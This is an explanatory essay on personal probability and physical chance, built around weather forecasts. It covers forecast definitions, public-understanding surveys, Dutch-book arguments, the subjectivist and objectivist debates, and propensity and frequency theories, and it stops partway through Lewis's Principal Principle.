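# Probability as personal assessment and as physical chance: how forecasters with different information can both be correct

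## What does a forecast of "30 percent chance of rain" say?

A probability is a number from 0 to 1, or from 0 to 100 percent, that expresses how likely an event is. Mathematicians, statisticians and philosophers largely agree on the rules probabilities follow but disagree about what they describe. Some hold that a probability expresses how strongly a particular person expects an event, given what that person knows. Others hold that at least some probabilities are features of the world, like the mass of a stone, and would exist even if nobody had ever made a forecast. Weather forecasting is useful for examining this dispute because forecasters publish probabilities every day, and anyone who keeps records can soon compare them with whether it rained.

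Two forecasters with good records can disagree about tomorrow. One gives a 70 percent chance of rain, and the other gives 90 percent. In the past, it has rained on about 70 of every 100 days when the first said 70 percent, and on about 90 of every 100 days when the second said 90 percent. Statisticians call this agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies calibration. But tomorrow happens only once, and it will be wet or dry. If only one forecaster is right about the chance of rain, we cannot tell which from their records. If both are right, "the chance of rain tomorrow" seems to have two values at once.

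### Event, place and period

Some disagreements of this kind are only apparent, because the forecasters have different events in mind. Official definitions exist to prevent this. The U.S. National Weather Service's *Precipitation Probability* defines the event as at least 0.01 inch of rain or melted snow, usually enough to make puddles, at any given point in the forecast area during the period the forecast names. A 40 percent chance of rain "this afternoon" in a county therefore means a 40 percent chance of at least 0.01 inch at any given point in the county between noon and 6 p.m. The period can last from 1 to 12 hours, according to *What Does Probability of Precipitation Mean?*, from the agency's Albany office.

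Tom Frame (2020), of the University of Reading, suggests imagining that you stand in one spot for the whole stated period and notice whether anything falls on you. Someone who did this every time the forecast was 10 percent should get wet about one time in ten.

Forecasters at the National Weather Service reach the number by multiplying two others:

chance of rain at a point = chance that rain develops in or reaches the area × share of the area it is expected to cover

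A forecaster who is 80 percent sure that showers will develop, and expects them to cover half the county, announces a 40 percent chance of rain. So does a forecaster who sees a broad band of rain that would soak the whole county but has only a 40 percent chance of arriving. Two forecasters can also seem to disagree when they are only describing different events. In the showery case, one might say 80 percent, meaning rain somewhere in the county, and the other 40 percent, meaning rain at your house, even though they expect the same weather.

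Professional forecasters mix these events up. *Subjective Probability Forecasting Experiments in Meteorology* (Murphy and Winkler, 1973) cites a questionnaire that Murphy and Winkler had given to almost 700 forecasters at the National Weather Service, which began issuing rain probabilities nationwide in 1965. The forecasters preferred different definitions and often used ones other than the official one. Murphy and Winkler also ran an experiment in St. Louis in the winter of 1972–73, in which they asked 14 forecasters for the chance of rain at each of five rain gauges and the chance of rain anywhere in the metropolitan area. Rain at a gauge is rain in the area, so the chance for the area can never be lower than the highest chance at a gauge, and it should be higher whenever rain might fall in the area but miss that gauge. On 89 percent of 770 occasions, the forecasters gave the same figure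 for both, and on nearly 8 percent they gave the area the lower figure.

The puzzle of the 70 and 90 percent forecasts therefore arises only if both forecasters mean the same amount of rain, at the same point, in the same hours. If they do, the difference between their numbers can't come from how they define the event.

### What people take the number to mean

Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005), in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, asked the public. In the autumn of 2002 they surveyed 750 people in public places in New York, Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens, and paid them for their time. They chose the cities for their different experience of such forecasts. New Yorkers had heard rain probabilities in the mass media since 1965, people in Amsterdam since 1975 and Berliners since the late 1980s. In Milan only websites carried them, and in Athens the mass media did not report them at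 all. Each person imagined a forecast of "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" and picked the best and the worst of these readings:

- It will rain tomorrow in 30 percent of the region.
- It will rain tomorrow for 30 percent of the time.
- It will rain on 30 percent of the days like tomorrow.

Gigerenzer and colleagues count the "days" reading as the correct one. About two-thirds of the New Yorkers chose it, but only between a fifth and a third of people in the European cities did. Europeans preferred "time" and most often named "days" as the worst of the three. The length of a country's experience with such forecasts did not explain the pattern, since Amsterdam had some exposure to them but did no better than would be expected of a city with none. People who had lived more of their lives with such forecasts were slightly more likely to choose "days", with a correlation of only 0.2.

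Asked to explain the forecast in their own words, many people restated it as "a 3 in 10 chance". Several in New York and Berlin thought it meant that three in ten meteorologists expected rain. A young woman in Athens came closer to the meteorologists' meaning: "If we had 100 lives, it would rain in 30 of these tomorrow."

People who hold either of the wrong readings believe that rain is certain and only its place or duration is unknown. In principle this could change what they do, but in the survey it made little difference. On average, people who chose "days" said they would take an umbrella on an hour's errand at a 56 percent chance of rain, compared with 54 percent for those who chose "time" and 51 percent for those who chose "region".

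Later surveys give mixed results, which depend heavily on how the options are worded. Fleischhut, Herzog and Hertwig (2020), in *Weather Literacy in Times of Climate Change*, put a similar question to a representative sample of 1,004 people in Germany in January 2017. Only 23 percent chose "days", while 47 percent chose the area. Even among 144 experts at the German weather service, 21 percent chose the area. Juanchich and Sirota (2018), in *Not as gloomy as we thought*, suspected that people avoid the correct option because "days like tomorrow" is an awkward phrase. They replaced it with one about the share of computer-simulated forecasts that contain rain, and 67 percent of those who picked one of the listed readings got it right, against 53 percent in an earlier study with the old wording. However, 29 percent of participants in their pilot study took the new phrase to refer to a count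 of forecasters, so some people may have picked the right option for a wrong reason. In a YouGov (2023) poll of Americans, 63 percent correctly interpreted "Precipitation: 80%" as "an 80% probability" of rain in their area. Because that option itself uses the word "probability", choosing it shows that a person has not confused probability with coverage, but not what they think a probability is.

The "region" reading is more reasonable than it looks in the surveys. Murphy and Winkler point out that the average chance of rain over a set of gauges equals the expected share of those gauges that will get wet. If gauge number *i* has probability *p*ᵢ of rain and there are *k* gauges, both quantities are (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₖ)/*k*. A 30 percent forecast for every point in a county therefore implies an expected coverage of 30 percent. But expected coverage is an average over tomorrow's possible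 outcomes. If a broad band of rain has a 30 percent chance of arriving, the actual coverage will be either 100 percent or zero.

### Days like which?

In a study published in 1980, the meteorologist Allan Murphy and three colleagues asked 79 residents of Eugene, Oregon, most of them students, what a 30 percent chance of rain meant. More than half took it to mean a 30 percent chance of rain somewhere in the area, and 39 percent chose the official meaning, rain at a particular point. Murphy's group concluded that people understand probabilities well enough but misunderstand the event being forecast. Gigerenzer and colleagues replied, based on their own survey, that the confusion comes at least partly from the *reference class*, the set of cases over which one is supposed to count. A forecast of "30 percent chance of rain tomorrow" mentions a single day without specifying that set.

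In 1971, Murphy and Robert Winkler had already defined the number without using a reference class. By their definition, a forecaster who says 30 percent is indifferent between three dollars for sure and ten dollars if it rains. They said explicitly that such a forecast concerns a unique situation, not a large collection of similar ones. Gigerenzer and colleagues observe that people judge a forecaster's accuracy over many days, whatever the forecaster had in mind on each of them. Both observations seem correct, since a forecast can be about tomorrow alone even though the evidence for or against the forecaster comes from many other days.

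It is also unclear which other days the 30 percent refers to. Gigerenzer and colleagues explain it in two ways, as the frequency of rain when the weather is like today's and as the frequency of rain when meteorologists make this prediction. These are different sets of days, since a forecaster may announce 30 percent both on a showery spring day and on a still, foggy autumn day with a front far out to sea. The days "like today" form a set only after someone has decided which features of the weather count, and a forecaster who looks at air pressure will collect a different set from one who looks at the wind.

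### The kinds of probability

The statistician Philip Dawid distinguishes several notions that people confuse in everyday talk about chances. The definitions below draw on his *On Individual Risk* (2018).

The *relative frequency* of an event in a set of cases is the number of cases in which it occurs divided by the total number of cases. If it rains on 300 days out of 1,000, the relative frequency of rain is 0.3. This number describes the whole set, and a different set will usually have a different relative frequency. Tomorrow by itself is a set of one day, so its relative frequency of rain can only be 0 or 1.

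*Personal probability*, which many writers call credence or subjective probability, is a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly a person expects a single event, such as rain tomorrow, given what that person knows. In Dawid's example, a forecaster puts the chance of rain at 40 percent based on past weather. The same forecaster would probably give a different figure after seeing the output of a meteorological computer, even though the weather itself had not changed. A forecaster's *information base* is everything the forecaster takes into account in giving a probability.

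*Physical chance* is a probability that is supposed to belong to the event or its physical set-up, regardless of what anyone knows. Philosophers who defend the idea often call it a propensity. They say that a particular coin, tossed in a particular way, has a tendency of some definite strength to land heads, much as arsenic has a tendency to kill whoever swallows it, even if nobody ever does. A physical chance of rain tomorrow would be a fact about the atmosphere this evening. Dawid finds little guidance in this literature on how to determine the value of such a chance, except by going back to frequencies.

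A *conditional probability* is the probability of one event on the supposition that another has occurred. In symbols, the probability of A given B is

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B), provided that P(B) is greater than 0.

For frequencies, conditioning on B means discarding every case in which B fails and counting how often A occurs among the rest. For a person, it describes how information changes expectation. Dawid imagines someone who knows nothing about a coin and gives a probability near 0.5 to heads on the 101st toss. After learning that the first 100 tosses produced 75 heads, the person might well move to a probability near 0.75. The first probability was not a mistake, because it was based on what the person knew before learning those results.

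The simplest forecast in use is the *climatological forecast*, which assigns each day the long-run frequency of rain for that place and season. Anyone with an almanac can issue it without checking the current weather. In a place where it rains on 30 percent of days in every season, the forecast is 30 percent every day.

### A record of 1,000 days

An invented town makes these notions easier to compare. Its one rain gauge collects at least 0.01 inch between 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. on 300 days out of 1,000. The evening before each day, an observer notes whether the barometer, which measures air pressure, reads low or high and whether the wind blows from the west or the east. These notes divide the days into four equal groups.

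| Barometer | Wind | Days | Days with rain | Dry days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | West | 250 | 200 | 50 |
| Low | East | 250 | 50 | 200 |
| High | West | 250 | 40 | 210 |
| High | East | 250 | 10 | 240 |
| **All days** | | **1,000** | **300** | **700** |

Each instrument adds information to the other. Rain is four times as frequent after a west wind as after an east wind when the barometer is at the same level, and five times as frequent after a low barometer as after a high one when the wind is from the same direction. The example is simpler than any real climate, because the seasons make no difference in this town and the frequencies stay the same from one 1,000-day period to the next, so a forecaster who has studied the past can rely on it.

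Four forecasters work there, and they differ only in their information bases. The *climatological forecaster* knows only that it rains on 300 days in 1,000. The *barometer forecaster* reads the barometer every evening and knows how often rain has followed each reading, but doesn't know the wind direction. The *wind forecaster* knows the wind direction and how often rain has followed it, but has no barometer. The *two-instrument forecaster* sees both and knows the whole table.

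Suppose the barometer is low this evening and the wind is from the west. The climatological forecaster counts tomorrow among 1,000 days. The barometer forecaster counts it among the 500 days that followed a low barometer, and the wind forecaster among the 500 that followed a west wind. The two-instrument forecaster counts it among the 250 that followed both. Tomorrow belongs in all four sets, and the relative frequency of rain is different in each.

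## What is a probability, on the view that it is a personal assessment?

On the evening with a low barometer and a west wind, the town's four forecasters put the chance of rain tomorrow at 30, 50, 48 and 80 percent. If probability is a personal assessment, these forecasts don't conflict, because each number describes how strongly one forecaster expects rain, not a property of tomorrow.

The British mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey and the Italian actuary Bruno de Finetti developed this view independently in the 1920s. Both took frequencies into account, since people who have seen rain on half of all similar days usually come to give it a probability of about one half. But in *Truth and Probability*, Ramsey (1926) denied that a belief about a single case could simply be a belief about a frequency, because the choice of which other cases to count is partly arbitrary.

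### Measuring a belief by a bet

If a probability is a strength of belief, we need a way to put a number on it. Ramsey considered measuring the feeling of conviction, but rejected this because people often feel nothing about the things they are surest of. He proposed to measure a belief by what a person is prepared to do because of it. In his example, a traveller at a crossroads thinks one road is probably right, and sees someone across the fields who would know. The surer the traveller is of the road, the shorter the detour he is willing to make to ask.

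Suppose that reaching the right town is worth *r* to the traveller, that reaching the wrong one is worth *w*, and that the longest detour he would accept costs him *c* in trouble. If he asks, he gets *r* − *c* for certain. If he doesn't, he gets *r* with probability *p* and *w* with probability 1 − *p*. At the longest acceptable detour he is indifferent between the two, so

*r* − *c* = *pr* + (1 − *p*)*w*, which gives *p* = 1 − *c*/(*r* − *w*).

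Suppose a traveller values reaching the right town 10 units more than reaching the wrong one. If he would accept at most 3 units of trouble to find out for certain which road is right, his degree of belief that he is already on it is 0.7.

A person's probability can also be defined by the price they would put on a bet, as de Finetti did in lectures he published in 1937. Suppose a ticket pays $10 if it rains tomorrow and nothing if it doesn't. If you would be equally willing to buy or sell the ticket at $3, your probability of rain is 3/10. Murphy and Winkler's definition of a 30 percent forecast uses the same idea.

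### Prices that guarantee a loss

A person can name inconsistent prices. In Murphy and Winkler's St. Louis experiment, forecasters sometimes gave rain in the whole metropolitan area a lower probability than rain at a gauge inside it. Suppose one of them gave 40 percent for the gauge and 30 percent for the area, and was willing to trade $10 tickets at those prices. A bettor could then sell the forecaster a ticket on the gauge for $4 and buy one on the area for $3.

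| Weather | Forecaster's gain on the gauge ticket | Forecaster's gain on the area ticket | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain at the gauge | +$6 | −$7 | −$1 |
| Rain in the area but not at the gauge | −$4 | −$7 | −$11 |
| No rain in the area | −$4 | +$3 | −$1 |

The forecaster loses at least a dollar in every case. Philosophers call a set of bets like this a *Dutch book*. To arrange it, the bettor needs to know only the forecaster's two prices, and nothing about the weather.

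Nobody can do this to a person whose prices obey the rules of probability. Each ticket then costs its expected payoff, calculated with the person's own probabilities, so any combination of bets has an expected gain of zero. A combination that lost money in every possible outcome would have a negative expected gain, so every combination must at least break even in some outcome. Probabilities that are safe from a Dutch book are called *coherent*.

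Ramsey mentioned the possibility of such a book only in passing, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* describes considerable debate about what he meant to prove by it. His main complaint seems to have been that an incoherent person's choices would depend on how the options were worded, which he called absurd. The St. Louis forecaster would pay more for the gauge ticket than for the area ticket, although the area ticket wins whenever the gauge ticket does. That is a mistake even if nobody ever bets against the forecaster. Ramsey concluded that the rules of probability are an extension of logic. Ordinary logic rules out contradictory beliefs, and the rules of probability rule out inconsistency among beliefs held only to some degree.

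### What new information changes

Ramsey also used bets to measure conditional probabilities. Your probability of rain given a low barometer corresponds to the price you would pay now for a ticket on rain that the seller will refund if the barometer turns out to be high.

Take the two-instrument forecaster, who knows the whole table, before the evening's readings. The forecaster's probability of rain is 0.3. The probability of a low barometer is 0.5, and the probability of a low barometer followed by rain is 0.25, because that happens on 250 days in 1,000. So

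P(rain | low barometer) = 0.25/0.5 = 0.5.

When the forecaster sees that the barometer is low, their probability of rain rises from 0.3 to 0.5. Seeing a west wind then raises it to 0.8. If the forecaster had checked the wind first, the probability would have risen from 0.3 to 0.48 and then to the same 0.8. Statisticians call this way of updating a probability *conditioning*.

Before reading the barometer, a forecaster can't expect it to raise or lower the probability of rain on average. Low and high readings each have probability 0.5, and a low reading would raise the probability of rain to 0.5, while a high one would lower it to 0.1. The average of these is 0.3, the present probability.

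Ramsey thought it obvious that an observation should change a person's beliefs in this way. Later philosophers tried to prove it with another Dutch book, which guarantees a loss for anyone who plans to do otherwise. Suppose a forecaster has the probabilities above but plans to raise the probability of rain to 0.7, instead of 0.5, on seeing a low barometer. Before the reading, a bettor who knows this plan makes two trades that the forecaster considers fair. The bettor buys a $10 ticket on rain from the forecaster for $5, refundable if the barometer is high, and sells the forecaster a ticket for $1 that pays $2 if the barometer is low. If the barometer is high, the rain ticket is refunded and the forecaster loses $1 on the barometer ticket. If it is low, the forecaster gains $1 on the barometer ticket but then buys back the rain ticket for $7, $2 more than it sold for, and so again loses $1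 overall.

### Unknown probabilities and missing information

On the personal view, people can't literally be ignorant of their own probabilities, though they often say that they don't know the probability of something. Suppose the two-instrument forecaster has read a low barometer but can't see the wind vane. Learning the wind direction would change the forecaster's probability of rain to either 80 percent or 20 percent. Since west and east winds are equally common when the barometer is low, the present probability is 50 percent, halfway between those figures. A forecaster who says that the probability is either 80 or 20 percent, and that it is impossible to know which without the vane, is uncertain about the wind direction rather than about the present probability.

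Other things can be unknown, such as how often it has rained or what somebody else thinks. A person may also have trouble settling on a price, and might buy the ticket at $4 and sell it at $6 but do neither in between. That person's opinion is vague, with no exact number hidden behind it, and more careful research on the weather would replace it with a new opinion.

A probability is incomplete unless it states the information it is based on. The American physicist E. T. Jaynes recommended always writing P(A | I), the probability of A given I, and never P(A) alone. Here I stands for everything the person knows at the start. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Probability is Subjectively Objective*, repeats this advice and gives the example of a coin that you have flipped and pressed to your arm. You give heads a probability of 1/2, while a friend who caught a slight glimpse of the coin might say 0.6. The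 coin already shows one side or the other, and you and your friend differ only in what you have seen. Your numbers are P(heads | what you saw) and P(heads | what your friend saw), so they do not contradict each other.

### One right answer or many?

So far Jaynes and de Finetti agree, but they disagree about whether two people with the same information may hold different probabilities. De Finetti allowed this as long as each person's probabilities are coherent. Ramsey had taken the same view, writing that a man's original expectations "may within the limits of consistency be any he likes". Jaynes held that each state of information has exactly one correct set of probabilities.

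Suppose Ana and Ben move to the town without having seen its records. They begin to note whether it rains on days that follow an evening with a low barometer and a west wind. Ana starts with no leaning either way, and reasons as though she had already seen two such days, one wet and one dry. Ben initially expects rain less and holds his opinion more firmly, as though he had already seen 20 such days, 6 of them wet. Each then adds the real days to the imaginary ones and divides the wet days by the total to get a probability of rain.

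| Days both have seen | Wet days among them | Ana's probability | Ben's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 8 | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| 250 | 200 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| 1,000 | 800 | 0.80 | 0.79 |

Ana and Ben are both coherent, and both condition correctly. After ten days they have seen the same weather, but Ana thinks rain is likely and Ben thinks it is slightly less likely than not. De Finetti would find no error in either view. He would add that people who start with different but not dogmatic opinions move closer to agreement as their shared record grows. By the thousandth day, Ana's and Ben's probabilities differ by about one percentage point.

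Jaynes would ask where Ben's 20 imaginary days came from. Ben has made a mistake unless they represent something he knows, perhaps that most towns in the region are dry. In that case, he and Ana had different information, and each may be right given what each knows.

Jaynes needed a rule for finding the correct starting point. The oldest candidate is to treat possibilities as equally probable when nothing one knows favours any of them, but the answer then depends on how one lists the possibilities. A newcomer who divides tomorrow into "rain" and "dry" gives rain a probability of 1/2, while one who divides it into "dry", "light rain" and "heavy rain" gives it 2/3. Ramsey raised this problem against the economist John Maynard Keynes, who had defended the idea that evidence fixes a single right degree of belief. He asked how anyone could use logic alone to divide the colours of the spectrum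 into equally probable bands. Jaynes later looked for probabilities that stay the same under every redescription that leaves the problem unchanged. This works well for a roulette wheel, where turning the numbers round by one slot makes no relevant difference, but it is much less clear which redescriptions would leave a weather problem unchanged.

The case is easier when two people have different information. On an evening with a low barometer and a west wind, the barometer forecaster says 50 percent and the wind forecaster says 48, and neither de Finetti nor Jaynes sees a contradiction. Jaynes would call both numbers correct, meaning that anyone with the same records and the same reading ought to give the same number. De Finetti would say only that both are reasonable opinions that most people with those records would share. The forecasters from the beginning, who said 70 and 90 percent,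 may both be right by Jaynes's standard if they know different things. If they know exactly the same things, at least one is wrong by that standard, though not by de Finetti's. It would be hard to prove that two forecasters know exactly the same things, since each remembers years of weather that the other does not.

Yudkowsky sides with Jaynes, with qualifications, and calls probability "subjectively objective", meaning that it exists in a mind but nobody can change it by wishing. In his example, you think a lottery ticket has one chance in a hundred million of winning, and the person beside you says 90 percent. You might agree that 90 percent follows from the strange opinions that person began with, but still not agree that the ticket will probably win. Yudkowsky admits that you are judging those opinions by your own, and that the other person can do the same to you. He doesn't think this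 makes all starting points equally good, because you are both trying to get the lottery right and most possible starting points would get it badly wrong. But Jaynes wanted a standard that would show the other person to be mistaken without relying on your opinions at all, and Yudkowsky's argument doesn't provide one.

### "Probability does not exist"

De Finetti wrote in the preface to his *Theory of Probability* (1970, English translation 1974) that "probability does not exist." Spiegelhalter (2024) takes up this claim in *Probability Probably Doesn't Exist*. He points out that a forecast of temperature or wind speed can be checked against a true value the next day, but a 70 percent chance of rain cannot, because no instrument measures probabilities. He argues that numerical probabilities are built from judgments and assumptions, and that in most cases they are not even estimates of some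 true quantity.

Spiegelhalter finds such judgments even where they are easy to miss. He sometimes asks an audience for the probability of heads and then shows them that the coin has two heads, so their "50–50" depended on trusting him. He also discusses a British trial of the steroid dexamethasone in more than 6,000 people in hospital with COVID-19. Among patients on ventilators, the daily risk of death was 29 percent lower with the drug, and the researchers calculated a 0.0001 probability of seeing so large a difference if the drug had no effect. That calculation assumes, among other things, that outcomes are no more alike for patients in the same hospital than for patients in different ones, which is false. The effect was so strong that the false assumption hardly mattered, but the 0.0001 was still not a fact of nature. Spiegelhalter makes a partial exception for dice, roulette wheels,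 gas molecules and genetic inheritance, and sets subatomic physics aside. He concludes that, for everyday purposes, probability probably doesn't exist, but that it is often useful to act as if it did.

The American statistician Andrew Gelman agreed, but thought the point applied to much more than probability. Gelman (2025), in *Why probability probably doesn't exist*, replies that straight lines and angles don't exist either. The angles of a triangle drawn on the ground don't add up to exactly 180 degrees, because the Earth isn't flat. Mathematical models are tools for describing reality, and Gelman sees no reason to single out probability. One of his readers objected that a triangle measures the same today as it did yesterday, but the probability that the Seattle Mariners had won the previous day's baseball game went from 0.54 to 1 once people knew the score. This seems to be a real difference,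 because on the personal view two forecasters who know different things can give the same event different probabilities, while two surveyors who measure the same angle should get nearly the same result whatever else they know.

In another reply, *What De Finetti Really Meant When He Said "PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST"*, Costa (2026) argues that de Finetti was rejecting only the "superstitious" belief in probabilities that exist in the world. In 1970 de Finetti had described probability as "a subjective way of expressing our degree of confidence", and people do have degrees of confidence. Costa therefore objects to the phrase "as if", because it makes probability a convenient fiction. For de Finetti, the rules of probability are the logic that anyone with uncertain beliefs must follow to avoid incoherence, whether or not it is convenient.

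Costa is right about de Finetti, but may be reading too much into Spiegelhalter's last line. Spiegelhalter finds it useful to imagine an objective chance, which doesn't make personal probabilities fictions. He takes the idea from a theorem de Finetti proved, which shows when a person's opinions about a series of events have the same form as opinions about an unknown chance.

### Are bets a good measure of belief?

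Ramsey himself listed most of the practical problems with using bets to measure belief. A second $10 is worth less to most people than the first, and if the stakes are small enough for that not to matter, people may not bother to think about the bet. Some people enjoy gambling and others hate it. He also noticed that the offer of a bet may change the opinion it was meant to measure. If a stranger offers you generous odds against rain, you may wonder whether the stranger knows something you don't.

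Eriksson and Rabinowicz (2013), in *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief*, develop that last worry. A bet measures how likely you think an event would be if you bet on it, which is not always how likely you think it is. Suppose you are 95 percent sure that you will place no bets today. You should pay nothing for a ticket on that proposition, because buying the ticket would make it false. Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek used the example of a Zen monk who has no preferences to raise a more basic difficulty. The monk believes some things about the valley in front of him more strongly than others, but he would not trade a ticket at any price, because he doesn't care whether he wins.

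Ramsey's own solution was to stop using money. He supposed that a person can rank whole ways the world might turn out, and built a scale of value from those rankings. If you are indifferent between getting *a* for certain and a gamble that gives you *b* if it rains and *c* if it doesn't, your degree of belief in rain is

(*a* − *c*)/(*b* − *c*),

with *a*, *b* and *c* measured on that scale. This takes care of the declining value of money and of small stakes that nobody can be bothered with. It doesn't help with the monk, who ranks nothing.

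Some philosophers think a better answer is to stop defining belief in terms of bets. Howson (2012), in *Modelling uncertain inference*, accepts much of the American philosopher Henry Kyburg's criticism of the careless use of Dutch book arguments. But he argues that Ramsey and de Finetti also offered a purely logical reading of the rules, as conditions of consistency, and that Kyburg's complaints do less damage to it. On that reading, the monk has degrees of belief like anyone else, and they are consistent or inconsistent whether or not he acts on them. A betting price is then a way of measuring belief, which works well for rain, because rain doesn't depend on who bets on it, and badly for propositions about one's own bets.

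### Why listen to a stranger?

The logical reading does not answer another complaint, that the public seems to have no reason to adopt a forecast that is only somebody's opinion. Coherence does not rule out ridiculous probabilities, just as logic does not rule out valid reasoning from ridiculous premises. In April 2009 Britain's Met Office announced that a "barbecue summer" was odds-on. Rainfall that summer was about 40 percent above average. The Met Office pointed out that it had given a 65 percent chance of warm, dry weather, which left 35 percent for the opposite. That defence is sound, but a forecaster who had announced 99 percent on no evidence would have been just as coherent.

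De Finetti's followers can reply that a forecast is evidence, like a barometer reading, and that the listener should condition on it. Suppose a resident of the town knows only that it rains on 30 percent of days, and hears the barometer forecaster announce 50 percent. The resident looks up the record and finds that the forecaster said 50 percent on 500 of 1,000 days, and that it rained on 250 of those 500. If the resident expects this record to continue, their probability of rain given the announcement is 50 percent, so a coherent resident will move from 30 percent to 50 percent. A resident who can also see a shower drifting towards the garden has information that the forecaster lacks, and should assign a higher probability.

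This explains why sensible people listen to good forecasters, but it doesn't oblige everyone to. A resident might start out firmly believing that past records mean nothing, and ignore the forecaster without being incoherent. De Finetti has to accept this. Jaynes could call the resident irrational, but only by showing which starting opinion was right. Ramsey thought that consistency was not enough, and that we also want our beliefs to agree with the facts. Coherence does have some connection with the facts, because Dawid proved that a coherent forecaster must expect to be well calibrated, but the forecaster may still turn out to be badly calibrated.

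### Events that happen only once

Many people accept probabilities for balls drawn from an urn, or for rain, but object to a probability that people will land on Mars before 2050. Nobody can repeat the years to 2050 and count how often a landing happens, so the number appears to have no basis.

The blogger Scott Alexander has defended such numbers several times. *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (Alexander 2024) argues that percentages allow finer distinctions than ordinary language. Nobody objects when an engineer who has studied the rockets calls a landing "very unlikely", but the same phrase describes a landing on Pluto by 2050 and a trip to another galaxy. A space agency might make different plans for a 5 percent chance and a 25 percent chance. Alexander's other main argument is that some people are good at estimating these probabilities. He cites the forecasting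 team Samotsvety, which might put the chance of a president's impeachment at 17 percent. Things to which the team gives 17 percent happen about 17 percent of the time, and a business that replaced the team's numbers with random ones would make worse decisions. He suggests that anyone who refuses to call the 17 percent a probability could invent another word for it and use it in exactly the same way.

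Alexander also argues that a probability needn't show how much the person giving it knows. On his view, you should give heads a 50 percent probability on a fair coin, and also on a coin you know is biased if you have no idea which way. In *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability*, the podcasters Ben Chugg and Vaden Masrani call it "insane" to use the same number for "equally likely" and for having no idea. They say they aren't defending the frequency view either.

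They are right that the two states of mind differ. On the personal view, the difference lies not in a single number but in how each person's probability would change after learning more. Suppose both coins land heads ten times in a row. Someone who is certain that the first coin is fair still gives heads a probability of 0.5 on its next toss. Someone who knows nothing about the second coin, and reasons as Ana did about the rain, raises the probability of heads on its next toss to 11/12, or about 0.92. A listener who hears only "50 percent" can't tell which kind of opinion it is and has to ask, as Alexander says. His further claim, that a person who knows nothing about a question should say 50 percent, is weaker. The newcomers who divided the weather into two possibilities and those who divided it into three knew equally little, but they reached different numbers.

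Masrani (2020) makes a more ambitious argument in *Probabilities Without Measurements*. He argues that nobody can predict the course of history, because it depends on discoveries we can't know about until we make them. He thinks this rules out probabilistic predictions too, because they would require a list of possible events that we don't yet have. The argument seems to prove less than he wants. A ticket that pays $10 if people land on Mars before 2050 has only two outcomes, so a person can price it without listing every rocket that someone might invent. The argument does give a good reason not to be too confident in that price.

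It also shows a limit to Alexander's appeal to track records. Forecasters have mostly earned them on questions that resolved within months or a few years, and it's not obvious that the same skill extends to questions about 2050. By de Finetti's definition, though, rain tomorrow is also a single event, and a price for it is the same kind of price as one for the Mars landing. The weather forecaster can compare a thousand forecasts with their outcomes in less than three years, while the Mars forecaster will have only one outcome and will have to wait until 2050 for it if nobody lands sooner.

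## Is there also a physical chance of rain, and would it settle who is right?

Suppose one forecaster announces a 90 percent chance of rain tomorrow and another announces 80 percent. The philosopher Richard Bradley, in *Conditional Chance and Warranted Credence*, argues that if each were only reporting a strength of belief, they could no more disagree than two people who give their own heights. Forecasters do seem to disagree, so Bradley concludes that they are talking about something other than themselves. A follower of de Finetti could reply that people can disagree even when neither has got a fact wrong. For example, if someone offers to buy or sell tickets that pay $10 if it rains, at $8.50 each, the first forecaster will buy and the second will sell. Believers in physical chance think the forecasters also disagree about a fact, because tomorrow's rain has a chance of its own that both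 are trying to estimate.

### Chance as a long-run frequency

The Austrian mathematician Richard von Mises, who developed his theory from 1919 onwards, defined probability as a frequency in an unending series of similar events. Let *f*ₙ be the share of wet days among the first *n* days. In the invented town, *f*₁₀₀₀ is 0.3. If *f*ₙ approaches a number *p* as *n* grows without limit, then *p* is the probability of rain in that series. Von Mises also required that the frequency stay the same when someone picks out days by a rule that ignores those days' outcomes. If wet and dry days alternated, the frequency of rain would settle at one half, but anyone who counted only every second day would get 0 or 1, so von Mises would not have assigned that series a probability.

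On von Mises's frequency theory, a single day has no probability. He thought a statement about the chance of one event was either meaningless or only an expression of belief. Forecasters who say 70 and 90 percent can both be right if each number is the frequency of rain in a different series of days, but neither has said anything about tomorrow in particular.

Dawid points out that unending series don't exist, so the limit is an idealisation that nobody can observe. Counting only the events that actually happen avoids this problem but creates a worse one. As Schwarz (2025) observes in *De Finetti's Gambit*, it would then be logically impossible to toss a fair coin an odd number of times, because exactly half of the tosses could not land heads.

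The American philosopher David Lewis gave a more general reason for distinguishing chance from frequency in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980). A fair coin can produce any frequency of heads, so the frequency can differ from the chance, and the two are therefore not the same thing. Lewis also did not think it helped to ask what frequency would result if someone repeated the toss forever, because many different endless sequences could result, with different frequencies.

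### Chance as a tendency

In the 1950s the philosopher of science Karl Popper proposed that a probability is a tendency, or propensity, of a whole physical arrangement. For a coin toss, the arrangement includes the coin, the hand, the table and the air. The tendency is present on each toss, so even a toss that is never repeated has a probability. For rain, the arrangement would be the state of the atmosphere this evening.

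According to Rosenthal's *Karl Popper's Propensity Interpretation of Probability*, Popper said in one account that such a tendency produces frequencies over a long run of repetitions, and in another that it produces the outcome of a single trial. Rosenthal has the same objection to both. We can explain what it means for sugar to be soluble by saying that it dissolves in water. But an arrangement with an 80 percent tendency towards rain doesn't always produce rain. We can say only that it makes rain 80 percent probable, which uses the word Popper wanted to explain.

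Another difficulty is that probabilities run backwards in time as easily as forwards. In the invented town, the barometer was low on the evening before 250 of the 300 wet days, so

P(low barometer the evening before | rain) = 250/300 = 5/6.

The probability that the barometer was low yesterday, given that it rained today, is valid, but today's rain has no tendency to lower yesterday's barometer. The philosopher Paul Humphreys raised this problem in 1985, and Bradley takes it to show that propensities are not probabilities, even if knowing about them can justify giving an event one probability rather than another.

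### Lewis's Principal Principle

Lewis believed in chances for single events but did not begin by defining them. He began with how chance should guide belief. If you are sure that a coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads on the next toss, and you know nothing else that matters, your personal probability of heads should be 0.5. Lewis called the general rule the *Principal Principle*, because it seemed to him to capture everything we know about chance:

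C(A | X and E) = *x*.

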